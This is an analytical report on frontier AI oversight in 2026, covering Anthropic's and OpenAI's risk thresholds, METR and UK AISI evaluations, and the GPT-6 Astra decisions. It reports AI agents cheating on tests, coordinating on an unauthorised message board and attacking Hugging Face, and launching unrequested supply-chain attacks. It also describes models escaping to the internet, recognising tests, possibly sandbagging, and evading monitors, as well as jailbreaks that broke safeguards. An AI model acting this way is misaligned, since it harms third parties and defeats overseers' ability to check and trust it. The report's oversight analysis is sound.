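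The first serious disagreement came in May 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR received non-public material, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the risk could still have been low. METR published an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's planned changes to the public report, and it still found the argument inadequate.

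In its 186-page August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They called their review relatively lightweight because they had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from. According to thezvi, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

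### How Anthropic decided it had crossed a threshold

The best-documented threshold decision so far is Anthropic's on automated research. Between August and November 2026, the company went from saying that its models had not reached the threshold to announcing that they had.

Anthropic had changed the threshold's definition on 8 July. Under the new wording, the threshold is not met while overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools make progress much faster than it would be without them. This distinction is sensible because the threshold is supposed to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which each model speeds up work on the next. But Anthropic made the change a week before 15 July, and its August report assessed the models it had on that date. Anthropic disclosed the change in the report. A rule against loosening a threshold during an assessment would also have required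 it to apply the old definition alongside the new one.

In August, Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached the threshold. It was less confident than before, and its best task-based tests could no longer tell models apart because scores were too close to the maximum. METR then spent 11 weeks on the question with much deeper access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is a doubling, which is well inside that range.

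On 9 November, in the safety document for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its share offering, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about one model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. METR's review may have influenced the decision to say the threshold had been met, but Anthropic had already warned in an earlier filing that it "may imminently meet" it.

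The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses this threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold but none of its models has, it could argue that the requirement doesn't apply yet.

Outsiders can check some of this by reading the definition, comparing Anthropic's statements and plotting the test scores of its public models. But thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public scores alone are compatible with one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. Readers therefore mostly have to trust METR on the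 cause of the acceleration, which is part of the threshold's definition.

The weapons thresholds are even harder to check. For new weapons, Anthropic asks whether a well-funded team could use the model to do work that, with only the AI models of 2023, would require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. To settle this, testers would have to run long trials with an unfiltered model and then judge how far the results fell short of a working weapon. Some of the details would be too dangerous to publish. METR's model evaluations measure autonomous abilities, so its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 gives readers no independent check on whether that model crosses either weapons threshold.

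### Reviewing procedure and reviewing substance

Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to examine whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not to judge the outcomes. In an external review of a risk report, the reviewers judge the evidence, reasoning and redactions, and explain where they disagree.

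In reviewing its own compliance in 2024, Anthropic found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in both cases, but the second problem is potentially much more serious. A reviewer who checked only whether the tests took place on time would have missed it.

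A more worrying example is in the August 2026 report, where Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months before it noticed. The gap led Anthropic to raise its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A procedural reviewer could have confirmed during those months that Anthropic had classifiers and published its reports on schedule, but finding the gap would have required testing whether the classifiers covered what they were supposed to cover.

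Procedural review is still useful because it can catch a missing approval or an ignored staff complaint, and its questions usually have clear yes-or-no answers. Reviewing substance requires scarce experts, who may disagree with each other.

### The five questions applied to Anthropic

1. Who writes the standard? Anthropic does, and its board approves changes after consulting the trust. The company revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, and three of those revisions changed the definition of a threshold. It is considering another, to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

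2. Who checks? Anthropic's staff make the assessments, and METR has reviewed parts of them. METR has twice disagreed with Anthropic in public on important points, which is some evidence of its independence.

3. What may the checker see? This has depended on the review. METR's reviewers had only the internal report in October 2026, while those who published in November had extensive company data as well.

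4. What may the checker publish? Under the policy, reviewers in a full external review must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to criticise. The terms of the October review were stricter. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions. In November it could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. That right is valuable, because without it readers can't tell a complete review from a censored one.

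5. Who can stop a training run or a release? Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can, and no outside reviewer can. Reviewers normally receive the risk report after these two have approved it, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and may later require this. Even then, the two executives would already have made their decision.

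## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the GPT-6 Astra decisions

OpenAI's policy leaves the final decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, whereas Anthropic's leaves it to two executives. The hardest test of OpenAI's arrangement came in the second half of 2026, when GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at its highest danger level.

The latest published text of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is version 2, dated 15 April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document, much of which dates back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December, so the Astra decisions should be assessed against version 2.

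### Three tracked risks and two levels

The framework addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three AI capabilities that could lead to harm on that scale and sets two levels for each.

| Tracked ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without human help |
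| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

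The fivefold speed-up in the last row is a much higher threshold than the doubling in Anthropic's policy, although the two companies measure from different baselines. Version 2 also dropped persuasion from the tracked risks and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of topics for further research.

Every model rated High needs security controls during development, but only the two misuse risks, biological and cyber, also require safeguards against malicious users before release. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI's staff use it on a large scale. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, points out that no other category triggers this requirement. That looks like a gap, because a model that speeds up AI research would also do its work inside the company.

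At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 does not define that standard. Its appendix gives examples of safeguards for High only, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. The same critique, responding to version 2, objected that OpenAI had not yet worked out what it would do at that level.

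### How a decision is supposed to travel

Before OpenAI deploys a model that the framework covers, staff run automated tests and check the scores against warning levels set in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or the group needs more evidence. A second report describes how the harm could occur, the safeguards meant to prevent it, how well they work and how much risk would remain. The group then recommends deployment, further testing or stronger safeguards.

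OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and makes the final decision. The framework states that leadership can also decide without the group, and that the group cannot "filibuster".

The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. No outside reviewer has this much power. OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body in 2024, and its members examined the o1 model's safety tests before launch. Fortune (2025) quoted one of the company's sharpest critics as "cautiously optimistic" about the work of the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, particularly if his group could hire staff. A committee without staff has to rely on what management shows it.

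OpenAI decides when to involve outside reviewers. If it thinks a deployment warrants deeper testing, it will have third parties test the model's abilities, but only "when available and feasible". The advisory group may ask independent experts for an opinion but doesn't have to.

### Astra, from first warning to launch

On the evening of 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework calls for extra safeguards as soon as OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, even without proof that it has. The company moved Astra into more isolated environments, monitored every use of it as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new controls.

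Work that met OpenAI's new controls continued. Axios reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and that the framework required this. The framework actually calls for a halt. OpenAI could answer that Astra was not yet officially Critical, or that the new controls supplied the Critical safeguards standard that the framework lacked. Either answer is arguable, but outsiders had no published Critical standard to compare the controls with. OpenAI said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model, but it did not offer them a vote on what happened next.

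The two-week training pause, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 August, followed July's break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra took no part. No capability threshold required the pause. If OpenAI finds that its safeguards aren't working as expected, the framework obliges it only to check the information and review the safeguards. OpenAI went well beyond this by first stopping its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, and then clearing each type of work separately. A significant number of jobs were still waiting on 18 August. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, gave no date for their return. She said teams would be unable to proceed for as long as it took to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

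OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. It announced the restart on 1 September, the same day it formally designated Astra as Critical. The larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, so the halt rule would clearly have applied if the designation had come before the restart. OpenAI was already using its strictest controls for Astra work by then, so the delay may have changed nothing in practice. But by choosing the date of the designation, OpenAI also chose when its toughest rule took effect.

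In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI said that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Some of the evidence for the Critical finding came from Astra's attacks on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs code from web pages in the Chrome browser. During these attacks, Astra also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

The second finding depended on showing that Astra would not help attackers or attack systems on its own. To test whether it would attack on its own, OpenAI built decoys from the hardest tasks in the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. A model could work on its assigned task or attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, attacked them in 56% of the tests when it ran without its production safeguards, while Astra attacked them in none. This is a large improvement,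 but the tests were simulated, and a model that recognised the decoys might behave well for that reason alone.

The rollout began on 3 September. OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of testers and gave everyone else a more restricted model. The framework permits this by letting OpenAI argue that a dangerous ability is safe in the hands of people it has reason to trust. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

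It is unclear who made these decisions. OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September do not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. The framework gave final authority to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his delegate. But in a New York Times article republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, employees said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many everyday security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved.

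### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

The next pause began after 20 September, when a model in training reached the live internet. OpenAI's new monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI had announced the pause by 25 September, again in response to an incident rather than a threshold.

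The pause ended in early October, after 11 days. OpenAI now trains frontier models with no live internet access and has a central control that, IT之家 reports, can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Both are sensible responses, but no outside body had to confirm that they were enough before training resumed.

While the pause was still in force, The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI has since confirmed that it held the model back because it needed more time to meet its "safety standards", but has not said which ones. The closest rule in the framework is the requirement for safeguards against a misaligned model. One way to meet it is to show that the model follows instructions well enough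 to rule out severe harm, which would be harder to argue for a model that exceeds its authorised limits. The framework could therefore have led to this decision, but OpenAI has not shown that it did. OpenAI made the decision internally, and there is no sign that anyone outside the company was involved.

### Safety cases before training

On the same day as the GPT-6.1 report, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring a safety case, or at least structured safety documentation, before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives a fairly detailed account of the proposal.

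The case has to cover three layers of protection, the first of which is the training itself. The team must show that it isn't accidentally rewarding bad behaviour, which means repairing faulty training tasks that a model could cheat on and penalising attempts to exploit them. It must also track whether the model notices that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. According to The Indian Express, the software that grades a model's work should also not see its written reasoning. Otherwise, training could teach the model to write reasoning that looks innocent, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

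The next layer is containment, where the team has to argue that the model cannot get out of its sandbox (the sealed environment in which it runs) or the research systems around it. OpenAI recommends testing this by having copies of the model from earlier in training attack those systems. The last layer is monitoring, which must catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically.

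Once the case is written, a colleague looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to several senior leaders, including the head of research or a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can stop the run. The company should also have a plan ready for pausing every run that depends on the case if someone later finds a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw.

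The individual veto is the biggest improvement on the Preparedness Framework, in which leadership can overrule or bypass the people who assess risk. A head of safety who can stop a run alone is in a much stronger position than an advisory group that can only make recommendations. But the veto-holders are colleagues who work for the same chief executive. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* also reports that the research leaders in charge of a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but it may also mean that a research head judges a case they are responsible for.

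The board's committee and auditors would get access to the documents, with enough access for auditors to verify the claims. The public would see the findings of investigations into serious incidents. None of this gives an outsider a veto. The guidelines also don't cover internal or external deployment, for which OpenAI said in September it was still working on a framework. By mid-November, it said it had introduced safety cases. It also signed agreements with four outside assessors whose work is meant to complement the safety cases, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors' access falls short of what Altman had pledged.

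### Restraint, and who controls it

On a favourable reading of these months, OpenAI took its framework seriously. It published its definition of Critical in April 2025 and applied the same wording to Astra sixteen months later, even though the result was unwelcome and it could easily have rated the model High instead. Anthropic, by contrast, rewrote its research threshold a week before it assessed its models. OpenAI then delayed a flagship product and interrupted its most valuable training, although no law required it to.

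However, the framework accounts for only part of this restraint. It clearly shaped the decisions of 7 August and 1 September, but both long training pauses followed incidents, and OpenAI has not tied the GPT-6.1 decision to any particular rule. In those cases the public was relying on the judgement of management, which had favoured speed earlier in the year. According to the Times report, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no extra security followed. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously and recognises "a need to move faster" on security.

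Employees are best placed to notice when OpenAI breaks its own rules, and the framework lets any of them report a suspected violation. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote an open letter to the board, its safety committee and the advisory group, among others, asking the company to protect open discussion of safety. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but either way, colleagues may now hesitate to voice doubts about a model.

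If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that it announces the change, judges that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the competitor. These conditions are better than an unconditional right to match competitors, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The advisory group also makes a recommendation on any change to the framework, and the leadership makes the final decision, as they do for releases.

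On balance, the framework was useful in prompting OpenAI to slow down, because it gave the company a public reason to do so and made it awkward not to. It was much less useful for deciding when to start again, because OpenAI had never written the Critical standard that was supposed to end a halt. An outside check would therefore have added most to the decisions to resume training and to release Astra. Federal guidance published on 16 October does not provide that check. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guidance advises companies to work with independent auditors, but to resume training only if their own senior leadership is satisfied with the risk.

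OpenAI has asked for mandatory rules because, its chief global affairs officer said, the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments" (The Business Times, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). Its leaders have proposed shared limits that would start with a check on how well people can monitor a model. They have not yet said where the first threshold would lie or what a developer would have to do to pass (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

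## Outside testing of a model before release

In the most common form of external review, a developer gives a government body or a non-profit access to a near-final model, often for only a few days. For example, OpenAI let a British government institute test GPT-6 Astra before launching it. The testers try to find out what the model can do and whether its safeguards work. They report back to the developer and may publish some of their findings. The developer usually has no obligation to act on the findings.

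### Who does the testing

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The institute measures what models can do in areas such as cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, tries to break their safeguards, and increasingly looks for harmful behaviour that nobody asked for.

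Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also has voluntary testing agreements with developers, but it is in a much weaker position. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The article calls CAISI "tiny" and mentions departures but gives no headcount. One director lost the job within days of his appointment in April 2026. His successor resigned in July after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency was to fill in, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

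CAISI has also stopped publishing its findings, and in August Congress began asking why. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics fear that the move could lead CAISI to soften its findings, while others think it could bring the centre more money. The lack of published findings matters in either case, because a tester that cannot block a release depends largely on publicity for its influence. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding. The administration has meanwhile renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Amodei suggested that this body could determine when a pause is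 warranted, but it would need far more staff and money to do that well.

METR, the best-known non-profit tester, has published evaluations since March 2023, some with the developer's help and some without. Developers let it use their models for free but don't pay it.

### What each level of access shows

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts model access by depth. The table follows this scheme but separates reasoning traces and model versions without safeguards from plain queries.

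| What the tester gets | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|
| The public product only | How the model behaves behind its filters, but little about its underlying ability |
| Queries to an unreleased model | That it has certain abilities or weaknesses, if the tester finds them |
| The model's written reasoning as well | Whether a failure looks like refusal, lack of skill or deliberate underperformance |
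| A version without safeguards | Roughly what the model could do for someone who defeats the safeguards |
| Some internals, such as word probabilities, and the ability to train the model further | How likely rare answers are, and whether extra training brings out hidden abilities |
| Full internals, up to the weights | Whether the model has hidden behaviours that questions alone would miss |

If a model fails when a tester asks it to break into a server, the tester can't tell from queries alone whether the model lacked the skill or held back. Its written reasoning may show which, if that reasoning is honest. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped persuade METR that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

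Access to a model's internals helps testers most with rare behaviour, which can take tens of thousands of queries to observe. A tester who can see the probability the model assigns to each word can directly calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer.

Deeper access also creates risks for the developer. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a tester's notes on how to defeat a filter would help an attacker. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, list seven such risks, including theft of the model and logins that stay active after a test ends. Testers can have full access without being given the weights if they work through a controlled connection or at the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues think that these and other precautions would deal with most of the danger.

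Testers also need information about the model, such as its training data and its results in the developer's own tests. Charnock and colleagues therefore define three levels that combine model access with information. AL1 allows queries and provides minimal information, which might suit a minor update. AL2 adds access to some internals and provides substantial information, which might suit a large jump in ability. AL3 provides full access to internals and comprehensive information, for example when a release depends on the test result.

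### What outside testers are for

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three functions of outside assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Confirmation can include rerunning the developer's tests. For robustness, outsiders apply their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. For supplementation, they provide skills or staff that the developer lacks, for instance in classified fields.

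Robustness work is the most valuable of these to the public, because confirmation, which reruns a developer's test, can expose a scoring error but not a danger the test didn't cover. Supplementation is closer to contracting than to oversight. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a danger threshold, and that models near one might also need robustness work. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce testers, but the developer usually judges how near a model is to the threshold.

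### GPT-5.5 and the unverified fix

In April 2026, AISI tested GPT-5.5's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The model passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks on average, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, a task AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone, relying on safeguards to keep the dangerous abilities from ordinary users, while Anthropic was keeping Mythos from the public.

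AISI's experts broke those safeguards in six hours with a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But AISI could not properly check the final version. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that no developer should decide alone whether a model is safe to release.

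Hashim accepted that the fix might have worked and that OpenAI had other protections, such as monitoring users and banning accounts. His complaint is still strong, because fixing one jailbreak is little evidence that the model will resist the next. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI found in its first trends report that testers could get past the safeguards of every system they tried, though finding a universal jailbreak now took hours instead of minutes. The fictional developer Northgate had to repeat its tests with different experts after a fix. OpenAI had no such duty to AISI, although another short round of testing would have cost little compared with launching a flagship model.

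### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating problem

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol that June. OpenAI gave METR the final model and a version without safeguards, along with the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. This is more than many testers get, but all of the model access still falls into the shallowest of the access classes used by Charnock and colleagues.

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is how long the task would take a skilled person, not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR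 did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each way of handling the attempts in which a model cheated has a drawback. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Even the seemingly safe choice of counting them as failures can hide a skill that a cybersecurity tester would want to know about, such as breaking into the test environment. In July, AISI also reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

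METR considered none of the three numbers robust, but still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but the evaluation was meant to be independent and relied partly on the developer's own results.

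OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post. METR understood that the teams would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Astra in two simulations

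AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its September release, in a simulation with the model's cyber filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting harmful code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and their targets were outside the scope of the task. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally carried out such attacks after AISI specified which targets were allowed.

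OpenAI's own tests with decoys had found the opposite. Both sets of results can be accurate, because the simulations gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. This is the best argument for letting outsiders design their own tests, since a reviewer who only confirmed OpenAI's results would have concluded that Astra was better behaved than Sol. But AISI published its findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after the rollout began.

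On 1 December, AISI published results from its hardest test so far, a simulated company network with no deliberate way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the models had no safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router made the start easier than AISI intended. The result shows a serious ability, but it doesn't show that Astra could break into any well-defended company.

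### How much a final test can show

A test of the final version comes too late to prevent harm during training or internal use, and it leaves little time to act on bad results, as the GPT-5.5 case shows. METR adds that training could teach models to evade a developer's monitoring instead of behaving better, and that testers can't rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

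Outside testers often get very little time. They had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, whereas the European Union's code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, testers can usually run the methods they already have but not design new ones or repeat failed tests. In AISI's December test, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. At that length, only three runs can be completed one after another in a week, although testers can run several at once. A longer window causes delay and gives the developer more time to change the model, so the tested version may no longer match the released one.

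A model may also recognise that it is in a test. In April 2026, AISI placed an AI agent in a sealed environment and tried to hide who was running it, but the agent worked out the institute's name anyway. Such recognition particularly weakens reassuring results, such as the finding by Souly, Kirk and colleagues in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* of no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four frontier models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. It can also distort alarming results. Astra might have attacked more readily because it suspected its targets weren't real, and AISI names this kind of awareness as the main limitation of its supply-chain study.

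These are good reasons not to treat a pass as proof of safety, but much weaker reasons to abandon the tests, which regularly find dangerous abilities and flaws with little effort. AISI needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent and built an attack on it that worked about half the time. CAISI had early access to that product but attacked the released version, which customers were already using. A model cannot easily fake a successful break-in, so if testers see one, the ability is almost certainly real, even if the test was short and the model detected it.

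Outside tests can take months to prepare, even when individual runs are cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the December test cost $168, but Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the simulated network and expected no model released in 2026 to beat it. AISI now needs a harder one. The tests can also cause harm. In 10 of the 122 runs of one AISI cyber evaluation, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. A government that expands this kind of testing will have to secure its own test environments as carefully as it expects developers to secure theirs.

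### Assessing companies instead of models

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, addresses the problem of timing by examining how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI agents internally, independently of any launch. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

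METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not have kept a large one hidden from an active investigation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives some of the reasons. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but they were much worse at stealth and strategy. They routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken similarly drastic steps to gain lasting power. The companies' monitoring caught many violations, though a METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort.

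The companies had less control over this report than OpenAI had over the Sol evaluation. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had the right to approve. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments.

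However, any company could leave the project without public notice before it approved the use of its information. A company with embarrassing results could therefore have withdrawn without readers knowing it had taken part. The companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies. Readers can therefore learn that monitoring varied in quality, but not which company's was worst, so no single company came under much pressure to improve.

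METR lists a second exercise of this kind for August to October 2026. The better publishing terms did not immediately extend to tests of single models. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out a month after the Frontier Risk Report, still needed OpenAI's approval.

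## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR worked mostly with models and information that the four companies supplied. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the developer, usually in its offices, and see much of what its own staff see. METR carried out the first such assessment at a frontier developer in March 2026. By mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to longer arrangements, after an incident at OpenAI that tests of finished models could not have caught.

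### What the Hugging Face break-in exposed

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent proves its success by retrieving a secret string. One agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately, and on 8 July it set up an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used the board to help each other cheat. They soon had a general way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would fail them for using it. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, most commonly to learn how the scorer worked.

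OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR had tested in June, accounted for only about 5% of it.

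A release test would not have covered the prototype. Even a careful test of the prototype by itself might have missed the danger, because the break-in also depended on many agents finding a way to communicate and on weaknesses in OpenAI's containment and monitoring. An outsider who queries one model through an interface can't see either of these factors.

### The early engagements

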